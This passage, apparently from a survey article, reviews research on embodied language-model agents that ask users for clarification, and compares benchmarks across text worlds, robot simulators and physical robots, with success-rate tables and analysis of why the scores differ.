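| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot, no help | 62% | 51% | – |

Asking roughly doubled the sorting arm's success rate. KnowNo needed fewer questions than Simple Set but still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The kitchen robot, which had a target of 85%, chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks because some grasps failed, which the guarantee does not cover.

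KnowNo also ignores the consequences in the cup example. The user sets how often the robot may be wrong, and the same threshold applies to choosing a cup and to putting a metal bowl in the microwave. To account for harm, a developer would need to set a stricter threshold for dangerous actions. Later work has tried to improve the model's confidence estimates. *Introspective Planning* (2024) builds a knowledge base of example reasoning to bring the model's uncertainty closer to the actual ambiguity of the task.

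### Ask-to-Act: learning to ask by trial and error

KnowNo adds a rule to a model that has not been trained to ask, whereas *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* trains the model to ask, using a task called Ask-to-Act. A simulated robot receives a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, only one of which is right. The robot works from camera images, so it first has to find the cups. At each step it either chooses one of 116 skills, such as "pick" or "navigate" with a named object or place, or asks a yes/no question about the object's appearance, location or size.

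The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, which reads both images and text. Llama 3, a language model with access to the simulator's hidden state, listed the subgoals of each task and the question sequences that would identify the right object. The agent's reward at each step was

10 · (task completed) + 2.5 · (subgoal reached) + (reward for a useful question) − 0.05 · (question over budget) − 0.01.

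The rewards for useful questions add up to 1 over a task, and the budget is the smallest number of questions that could identify the object the user wants.

The table compares this agent with others in homes not used for training. The harder tasks require more questions than the training tasks, for example because there are four similar cups instead of two. The last column gives the ratio of questions asked to questions needed on the ordinary tasks.

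| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks | Questions per question needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full text description of the home | 56.1% | 47.3% | 3.2 |
| The same, with solved examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, text for what it has seen so far, with solved examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| Small model, fine-tuned on about 40,000 trajectories | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
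| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Random choice of object, then a perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |

The GPT-4o agents used ReAct prompts. With solved examples and a full description of the home, GPT-4o nearly always succeeded, but its success rate fell by 34 points when it had to explore, so much of the difficulty is in finding the candidates before asking about them. The trained small model did better than every agent that had to explore, although it had practised the task for 50 million steps.

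Without questions, the trained agent did no better than choosing an object at random. This result is much stronger evidence that asking helps than the results from ordinary ALFWorld, where an agent can find any suitable object by searching. The result still depends on a cooperative user, since a program with access to the hidden state answered the questions.

The trained agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed, perhaps because the penalty for asking was small compared with the reward for success. An extra question subtracts 0.05 from the reward, plus 0.01 for the step, while completing the task adds 10. Ignoring the small discount for delay, an extra question raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. When the researchers allowed more questions before the penalty applied, the agent asked more and succeeded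 more often.

However, an agent rewarded for reaching subgoals but not for asking useful questions asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed and still completed only 34.9% of the ordinary tasks.

### ALFWorld with part of the goal missing

In ALFWorld, an agent may be unsure because it can't find the mug or because the user never said where to put it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates these cases by having the model report, before each action, its confidence that the action will help and a score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request seems. If the incompleteness score is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

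Matsnev tested this on a version of ALFWorld in which half the requests, such as "put a mug somewhere", lack either the object or the destination. If the agent asks about an incomplete request, it receives the full goal and continues. The comparison agent reports only one confidence value and decides for itself when to ask.

The study scores these decisions by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that concern an incomplete goal) with recall (the share of incomplete goals it asks about):

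F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | F1, one number | F1, two numbers | Success, one number | Success, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 54.0% | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.68 | 41.2% | 37.3% |

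The new method raised the average F1 by 73%, but only to almost the same level as an agent that asks about every request, which would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is more informative here because always asking would score only 50%. Average accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, so the models did get better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones.

Better decisions about asking did not raise the average success rate. It fell by about four points, which is within sampling error for 100 tasks per model. The drop comes from DeepSeek, which lost 31 points, while the other models' average rose from 38% to 41%. DeepSeek's precision and recall imply that it asked questions on roughly two-thirds of the complete requests, up from about 40%. But too many questions can't be the whole explanation, because with a stricter threshold of 0.75, its F1 rose to 0.88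 and its success rate only to 34.8%. Matsnev suggests that the extra reporting itself lowers success, because in failed attempts the agents often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action.

Self-reported confidence was also too high, exceeding the actual success rate for all five models in every setting. An agent that used these numbers in the cup formula without adjusting them would ask too few questions.

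Sorokin and colleagues trained small agents for their dialogue version of ALFWorld, which limits them to eight questions. The agents had between 5 and 50 million parameters and started with no knowledge of language. They first learned to imitate 5,224 successful trajectories from Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. After this stage, the agents with 5, 10 and 50 million parameters completed 51.5%, 67.2% and 41.0% of 134 test tasks. After reinforcement learning, an agent with 5 million parameters averaged 74.4% over three training runs, compared with 67.9% for Gemma.

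The lead over Gemma is within sampling error, but it is striking that such a small agent came close. It also wrote only commands and questions, without any thoughts. Its prompt contained the whole conversation so far, the last six actions and their results, and a list of admissible actions. An agent trained for a narrow set of tasks can evidently use answers without reasoning about them in writing. It is unclear how much the questions contributed, because the researchers neither tested a comparison agent that couldn't ask questions nor measured whether the questions targeted the missing details.

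### Agents that don't notice the ambiguity

An agent can't ask about an ambiguity that it hasn't noticed. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, using embodied question answering, in which an agent answers questions about a home from a video or by exploring it. The researchers had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot, and judged that 32.4% of them lacked information the robot would need. They then built a test with 1,636 questions that an agent should decline to answer and 1,636 that it could answer.

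The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people recognised.

| Problem | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting on the wall beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The premise is false | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There is none.) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
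| The agent would have to touch something | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The evidence is missing | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| All | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini did worst when several objects fit the description, as in the cup example. None of the six models recognised more than 11% of these questions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

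Ambiguity also made exploration less efficient. When the researchers rewrote clear questions as ambiguous ones about the same objects, an exploring agent reached its target 61% of the time instead of 77% and processed 43% more images.

Telling the models when to decline did little to improve their judgement. With such a prompt, a small Qwen model declined 76% of unanswerable questions, up from 29%, but it also declined many more answerable ones, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. An exploring agent with a more detailed prompt declined nearly every question, including 99.5% of the unanswerable ones. In terms of the cup example, the prompts changed the threshold at which the model gives up but didn't make its estimate of p more accurate.

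Reasoning before answering didn't help either. The largest Qwen3-VL model recognised 31% of unanswerable questions without reasoning and 22% with it. Fine-tuning raised another model's rate from 27% to 83% by teaching it which wordings tended to mark an unanswerable question. The rate was the same when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, and a simple classifier based on word counts did about as well. Wording isn't enough in a real home, where a question about the white cabinet can be clear or ambiguous depending on how many white cabinets there are.

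### Asking too much

Making an agent ask more often doesn't ensure that it learns anything useful. When *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting on computer tasks, the model's average task completion on requests in simulated users' own words fell from 43.4% to 42.1%.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, had a separate small model ask questions for a customer-service agent. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent's success rate was 14.9%, compared with 15.4% when nobody asked anything. The researchers then trained it with a reward based on the user's true goal G, which is hidden from the agent during the task. For a question Q with answer A in context x, the reward was

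R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

where L is the length of the goal in tokens. A question therefore earns a reward only if the answer makes the model more confident in the true goal.

Training cut the number of questions to 1.3 per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%. That gain amounts to about two of 115 shopping tasks and one or two of 50 airline tasks, so it could be due to chance, but the drop in questions is large. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good worked less well. It reduced the number of questions only to 2.9 per task, and success on airline tasks fell from 13.3% to 8.0%.

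During training, Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed the goal in response to any question, the small model could have earned the reward with a vague one. Staying silent earns a reward of zero, and there is no penalty for taking up the user's time. Training therefore favours any question with a positive expected gain, however small, while the rule from the cup example would require the gain to outweigh the inconvenience of the interruption.

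## Results across text worlds, simulated homes and robot simulators

ALFWorld tests planning and search but not seeing or moving, so a high score predicts success on a visual or physical task only if planning and search are also the hard part of that task. Four benchmarks from late 2026 can test this with current models.

The broadest of the four benchmarks is Embodied Agent Arena, from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to test ten models, all able to read both text and images, on 1,000 cases, most of them from 32 older benchmarks. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents (language-model agents that can write and run programs) on tasks for 47 simulated robots. In *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 35 science experiments with a simulated robot arm. Artificial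 Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers ten household and industrial tasks.

The Arena also includes two household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR-1K. VirtualHome, from 2018, represents a chore as a program, meaning a list of steps such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out the milk. The agent works with symbols and needs neither vision nor movement. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 everyday activities, such as carrying in groceries, in a realistic physics simulator. The agent has to control a robot and usually has to get several objects into the right state.

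| Environment | Observation | One action | Limit per attempt | Success rule | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, text | Sentences | A command such as "clean cloth 1" | Usually 30–50 commands | All goal conditions hold | 93% on unfamiliar games (AdaStep, 2026) |
| ScienceWorld | Sentences | A command such as "open door" | 100 steps | All required goals met | 64 of 73 (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
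| VirtualHome | Symbols | One program step | 16 steps | All goal conditions hold | 20 of 21 (three models, October 2026) |
| ALFRED | Images | Searching, navigating or handling an object | 120 steps | All goal conditions hold | 15 of 20 (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Robot's view of the scene | A robot motion or skill | 180 minutes | All goal conditions hold | 0 of 5 (all ten models, October 2026) |
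| Embodied First Exam | Robot's sensors | A short series of robot motions | A time limit for each task | Each task's own rule | 153 of 456 (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |
| EmbodiedLab | Three cameras | Joint positions or a gripper command | Simulated and real time | Accurate result, valid evidence, tidy bench | 41% (Claude Opus 5.5, 2026) |
| Humanoid test | Head camera | Movements of the body and hands | – | Each task's own rule | 61 of 100 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

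### Ten models on the same tasks

In the Arena, each model attempted 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks once each. For planning, the environments supply ready-made operations, such as opening a named cabinet. For manipulation, the model directs a robot through motions or skills. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in four of the planning environments, then the overall success rates. The ALFWorld tasks here use images instead of text.

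| Model | ALFRED (20) | ALFWorld, images (20) | ScienceWorld (73) | VirtualHome (21) | All planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 14 | 64 | 20 | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 | 16 | 52 | 20 | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 6 | 59 | 20 | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 9 | 43 | 15 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 4 | 45 | 17 | 48.4% | 18.7% |
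| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 4 | 38 | 19 | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3 | 2 | 29 | 19 | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0 | 4 | 14 | 11 | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Models that did well in ScienceWorld also tended to do well on the 40 household tasks with images, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of scores (1 would mean the same order). But ScienceWorld scores are a poor predictor of how many household tasks a model will complete. Fable solved 81% of the ScienceWorld tasks and 33% of the household ones, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 71% and 75%. VirtualHome scores are a worse predictor, because even Qwen 3.8 Max solved 19 of the 21 VirtualHome tasks but only five of the 40 with images.

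ScienceWorld is less closely correlated with manipulation, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Opus 5.5, for example, came fifth in ScienceWorld and first in manipulation. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Stronger models also tend to do better on every task, which would produce some correlation even between unrelated skills.

Only eight of the planning tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those were in VirtualHome. Another 15 were solved by none. Eight of these 15 required a simulated person to walk to a piece of furniture and sit down. Astra got within 20 cm of the seat and issued a "sit" command in five of the eight, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven, but the simulator never registered the person as seated. In one case Gemini 4 Argon reported that it was sitting and ended the attempt.

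Agents failed some household tasks because they didn't check the result against the goal. In one ALFRED task, DeepSeek cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub" when the goal required "BathtubBasin", so it finished with one of three conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three.

Recovery was harder with a robot arm. In ten of the manipulation tasks, the arm had to carry out five instructions in a row. Five of the models completed the first instruction in seven or eight of the ten sequences. Astra completed the third instruction in seven sequences and all five in three, while Fable never completed the third. Across all ten models, 65 of the 100 attempts included a code error. Error messages helped the agents get their code running again in 62 of those attempts, but they finished the sequence in only three.

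### What images add

Text worlds and visual simulators differ in what the agent observes and in how much each action does. The success rate of Shridhar and colleagues' ALFWorld agent fell from 35% in text to 10% with images. Vision alone can't explain the drop, because the agent also had to walk through the rooms instead of using the "go to" command.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with images and then with only the written feedback on their actions, changing nothing else. The models attempted 300 tasks from each of two task sets that use large actions. One set is based on ALFRED, and the other involves rearranging objects in the Habitat simulator.

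| Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED-based | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Habitat-based | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |

The images did not help. The only difference larger than about one standard error was that GPT-4o-mini did better on the ALFRED-based tasks without images. Images probably did not help because the prompt lists the valid commands, and one of them is "find", as in "find an apple". The simulator then locates the object, so the agent can work from the list and the feedback.

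When the agent had to navigate or move a robot arm in small steps, removing the images cut performance by 40–70%. The models tested date from early 2025, and current ones make better use of images. But an agent gains little from images if its commands already locate the objects, so a benchmark that supplies them can still mainly test the same planning as a text world.

### How much one action does

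*LangSuit·E* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the actions GPT-3.5 could take in a text world. In one setting, the agent could move one step ahead or turn by 90 degrees. In the other, it could also go directly to any location it could see. In both, the text described only what was in front of the agent. The study also compared an act-only prompt with a ReAct prompt, making it one of the few tests to vary both action size and the use of thoughts.

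| Task | Small steps, act-only | Small steps, ReAct | "Go to", act-only | "Go to", ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction in a grid world | 13% | 12% | 77% | 84% |
| Household chore based on ALFRED | 9% | 14% | 23% | 22% |
| Rearrange a room | 8% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Answer questions about a room | 21% | 10% | 43% | 50% |

Adding "go to" raised success in the grid world by 64 points without thoughts and 72 with them. Adding thoughts changed success by at most seven points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 tasks. On household chores, the effect of thoughts was also within sampling error.

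When the agent moved in small steps, writing thoughts halved its accuracy on the questions, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. Jia and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning led to more invented facts. On household chores in small steps, the ReAct agent averaged 45 actions and the act-only agent 23, and these longer attempts took the ReAct agent over the step limit. In the other three tasks, the ReAct agent took fewer small steps than the act-only agent. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards, so these results mainly suggest that a gain from thoughts in ALFWorld may not carry over to smaller actions.

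EmbodiedLab makes a similar comparison with current models on a physical task. In one experiment, the agent has to find the concentration of an acid. It moves the robot arm to add another solution, reads a pH meter through the cameras, and decides when it has enough readings. The acid's concentration changes with each attempt, so the agent can't recall the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25.7%. The other four models succeeded in at most 8.6%.

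Gao and colleagues then took parts of the work away from the agents on five of the tasks. The last row of the table covers 27 tasks.

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move the arm and read the instruments, using a written method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan the experiment and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
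| Read the instruments, using a written method | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from written readings | 96% | 96% | 100% |

In the third row, commands such as adding solution always work, as they do in ScienceWorld. The same models completed 70–90% of the experiments this way but 0–20% when they had to move the arm. The scores are consistent with two attempts per task, which would mean about ten attempts per model in each of the first four rows, but the difference is too large to be chance. For these experiments, a good result with text-world commands gave almost no indication of whether the agent could do the job with a robot.

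Giving the agents the method didn't help them move the arm. When the operations already worked, it seemed to make the agents slightly worse, and they succeeded in about 19 of 30 attempts instead of 24, though this could be chance. The researchers saw agents follow the written steps without adapting to the state of the bench. For instance, some read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. ALFWorld rarely exposes this weakness of fixed plans, because its objects do not move while the agent is reading.

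Exact depth measurements and a program that planned collision-free movements changed success rates by at most ten points. The remaining failures often happened on contact, when a grasp slipped or a part tipped over.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its robot tests. Its models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

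### Exact information and second chances

Embodied First Exam tests agents in two settings that differ in how much the simulator helps them. In the "privileged" setting, the agent can read the exact state of every object and reset the simulation as often as it likes. It then submits a series of movements or a program that controls the robot, and a separate program checks the result. In the "standard" setting, the agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and, in most tasks, cannot reset the simulation. In both settings, the world pauses while the agent thinks.

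On the 391 tasks available in both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in the privileged setting and 30% in the standard setting. To find out why the results differed, Wang and colleagues ran it again with parts of the privileged setting's help added back.

| What Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Exact object states | 45% |
| Resets | 53% |
| Exact object states and resets | 68% |
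| Full privileged setting | 77% |

Resets helped the agent more than perfect information did. It could also save the state of the world partway through a task and return to it later, which let it retry a difficult step without repeating everything before it. Two-thirds of the successes with resets came after the agent had returned to a saved state. Like the best of the programs that Oota and colleagues used in ALFWorld, this kind of help is rarely available in a real kitchen, where a robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

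Losing this help hurt precise work most. Of the attempts that reached the step of assembling parts, 34% failed there in the privileged setting and 80% in the standard one. For placing an object, the rates were 23% and 35%. At steps that needed precision, knowing the exact positions hardly helped Astra unless it could also reset.

The researchers also divided tasks into stages to locate the failures. Putting a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, has three stages: opening the fridge, putting the tomato inside, and closing the fridge again. In the standard setting, 264 tests had a single stage where failure was most common, and in 65% of those tests it was the first stage. This is partly because every attempt reaches the first stage but many don't reach the third.

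Different agents tended to fail at the same stage of a given task. Among the three strongest agents, 56% of pairs of failed attempts at a task failed at the same stage, compared with the 31% expected from where failures usually occur in other tasks. This does not fit the formula pᴺ, which assumes that every step is equally risky. A few difficult stages seem to account for many of the failures, so reducing errors on the easy steps would improve the success rate less than the formula predicts.

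Other language models labelled the stages. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same family as Astra, labelled most of them, which makes comparisons between agents less certain. The success rates don't depend on these labels.

### When the world does not wait

ALFWorld and most other simulators pause while an agent thinks. Wang and colleagues ran each of 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents in the same scene, both with the clock paused and with it running. The running clock ran in real time, or at a fixed fraction of that speed where the simulation was too demanding.

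| Agent | Solved with the clock paused | Solved with the clock running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Together, these three agents solved 48 of 162 tests with the clock paused and 26 with it running. Astra's drop of six tasks could be due to chance, but the combined drop is too large for that. The researchers chose tasks in which timing matters, such as catching a ball, so the drop should be smaller for tasks where it matters less, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

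The agents also worked differently depending on whether the clock was paused or running. In 61% of a sample of attempts with the clock paused, the agent controlled the robot directly. It sent a short series of movements, looked at the result, and chose the next. With the clock running, 97% of attempts used a program the agent had written, and in 82% that program also responded to new sensor readings while the robot moved. The agent still reasoned, but mostly before the fast part of the task or between runs of its program.

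Long delays between commands are a practical limit on alternating thought and action. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that control robots, attributes these delays to slow thinking and limited internet speeds. A program written by the model can react within a fraction of a second, but only to events it was written to handle. Fast reactions weren't enough in a simulated soccer match, where agents with only sensor readings never won when they wrote the robots' walking movements by hand. All four wins under that condition came from attempts that had used reinforcement learning to train a controller.

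The experiment changed the clock but ran all agents at high reasoning effort, so the results can't show whether an agent that reasoned less would have done better with the clock running.

### A humanoid in ten tasks

The Artificial Analysis test is closer to household work. The model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, it has five practice attempts in different rooms and can write notes and code during them. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms. It starts each one with a copy of its notes and code but no other memory of the practice.

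GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

Some ordinary chores went much worse. In 90 attempts across all the models to move a dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No attempt to load a washing machine got even one item inside. In ALFWorld, putting a plate somewhere takes a single command, so the agent only has to choose the right one. In the dishwasher task, every model could work out from the instruction where the dish should go, but success depended on whether the robot's hands could get it there.

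These scores may soon be out of date. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, progress was much faster between August and November 2026 than in the preceding year. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. The Arena and Embodied First Exam used GPT-6 Astra, an older version than the one in the humanoid test.

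### Why the scores are not directly comparable

The examples and practice agents receive differ between benchmarks. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts contain two solved games of the same type as the one being attempted. Artificial Analysis gives the model practice attempts but no solution. Embodied First Exam removed the original benchmarks' demonstrations so that agents could not copy them.

Agents also choose from different sets of commands. The ALFRED-based prompt in EmbodiedBench lists between 171 and 298 valid actions, depending on the scene, while a robot with free joint movement has no such list. The wording of commands can matter too. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) trained their household agent on altered commands, such as "grasp the object" instead of "pick up the object", so that it could handle different sets of actions.

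A limit on rounds can also cut an attempt short. In the Arena's household and ScienceWorld tasks, the model has at most eight rounds. In each round, it writes a piece of code, which can contain several actions, and then reads the results. In one ScienceWorld task, DeepSeek used three rounds to inspect its surroundings and ran out of rounds with 89 of its 100 steps unused. An agent that writes one command per round can give at most eight commands, which is too few to finish many tasks, however good its choices.

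The choice of test tasks can change a score just as much. ALFWorld studies usually report results on 134 unseen games, while the Arena uses 20 tasks with images. Gemini 4 Argon won 16 of those 20, a success rate of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Embodied First Exam selected 456 hard tasks from 1,156, leaving out most of those that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved. The 34% success rate is therefore not an estimate for robot tasks in general. Luna belongs to the same family as Astra, so the selection may also have removed tasks that suit Astra.

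Some scores, such as PaLM's 71% in ALFWorld, are the best of several runs. The Arena's planning and manipulation scores come from a single attempt at each task. Combining attempts would raise these scores too. Astra solved 126 of the planning tasks, but 142 were solved by at least one of the ten models.

How researchers weight the tasks can change which model ranks first. In manipulation, Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 47.8% to 44.0% when every task counts equally, but Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5% when each of the 13 source benchmarks does.

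The software around the model also affects results. Wang and colleagues ran the same models in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | In Codex | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% |

Astra came first in Codex and last in Claude Code. The models connected to other companies' software through an adapter, which may have reduced their performance somewhat. Still, the 12-point change is larger than Astra's lead over either of the other models in Codex, so an agent's ranking depends on more than its model.

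### Which benchmarks vary thinking or asking

Of the benchmarks in this section, only LangSuit·E compares agents with and without written thoughts on the same household tasks. The Arena, Embodied First Exam, EmbodiedLab and the humanoid test compare models, tools or conditions, so their results can show where an agent that reasons fails, but not how much the reasoning helps. In the Arena, the amount of reasoning also differs between models, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort and Astra and Fable at high effort for most tasks.

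In a small test, Qwen 3.5 27B reviewed its own answers to 18 questions about spatial relations, such as which side of a girl faces a car. It corrected one wrong answer and changed two right answers to wrong ones. The images were fixed, so the model had nothing new to observe during the review, and the test is only weak evidence about reasoning that follows an action.

Questions to a user are even rarer. LangSuit·E has an "ask" command, and in a printed example the agent asks where a gold vase is, learns that it is on the left, and turns left. But Jia and colleagues don't compare success rates with and without it. None of the four benchmarks from late 2026 measures the effect of asking a user. The agent in the humanoid test can't ask which dish to load, and the task never requires it to.

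Tests in RoboColiseum, another robot simulator, removed parts of what an agent normally reads between actions. Removing feedback on how far the robot's movements had missed their targets lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In a separate test with four arrangements of a block and a box, the agent put the block in the box in all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to put it down.

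## Reports from physical robots

A video of a robot fetching a sponge shows that the robot can do it at least once. It doesn't show how often the robot fails, or whether it needed written reasoning to succeed. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the task, count every attempt and change one part of the system at a time. The cost of running such tests is one reason why it is hard to tell which robot-control systems are better, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

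### SayCan: steps that are both useful and possible

In 2022, a language model could list sensible steps for cleaning up a spill, but the list might include a vacuum cleaner that the robot didn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had the model score a fixed list of skills instead of writing its own steps. Their robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. A second model estimated from the camera image how likely each skill was to work at that moment. SayCan multiplies the two numbers,

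score = p(ℓ | i, earlier steps) × p(c | s, ℓ),

and runs the skill with the highest score. Here i is the instruction, ℓ is the description of a skill, s is the current state of the robot and the room, and c means that the skill succeeds.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Useful next step? | Will it work here? | Score |
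|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but the combined score is highest for looking for one first. Once the sponge is in view, the second number in the score for picking it up rises, and that skill has the highest combined score in the next round.

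Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, some of which needed more than ten skills. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct plan for 84% of instructions and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%, so the change of kitchen affected how well the robot carried out plans more than how well it chose them.

Without the estimates of what would work, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The 95% interval for the drop is about 5 to 28 points. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when part of the job was already done.

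Standard SayCan scores skills without first writing out any reasoning. It had trouble with requests containing a negation, so the researchers also tried having the model write a short explanation before scoring. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, this version wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and then planned the right steps. The researchers give a few such successes but no success rate, so the examples show that written reasoning can help but not how much.

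### Inner Monologue: reporting what happened

SayCan adds each skill it has run to the prompt, whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the estimates of what is possible may change, but the prompt doesn't mention the slip. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds text to the prompt after each skill, stating whether the skill succeeded and which objects are present. In some demonstrations, the model could also ask a person a question, and the answer was added to the prompt.

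They compared this system with SayCan in 120 attempts at eight tasks in an office kitchen. In some attempts, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. The table gives success rates.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Moving around and handling objects | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
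| Handling objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving around and handling objects, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Feedback mattered most when people interfered. SayCan almost never recovered because it had no explicit way to retry, while the system with both kinds of feedback could repeat a failed skill or choose another. The overall rates are consistent with about 40 attempts per system, in which case the interval for the full 30-point gain would be roughly 9 to 50 points. The rates for individual rows are based on only a few attempts each.

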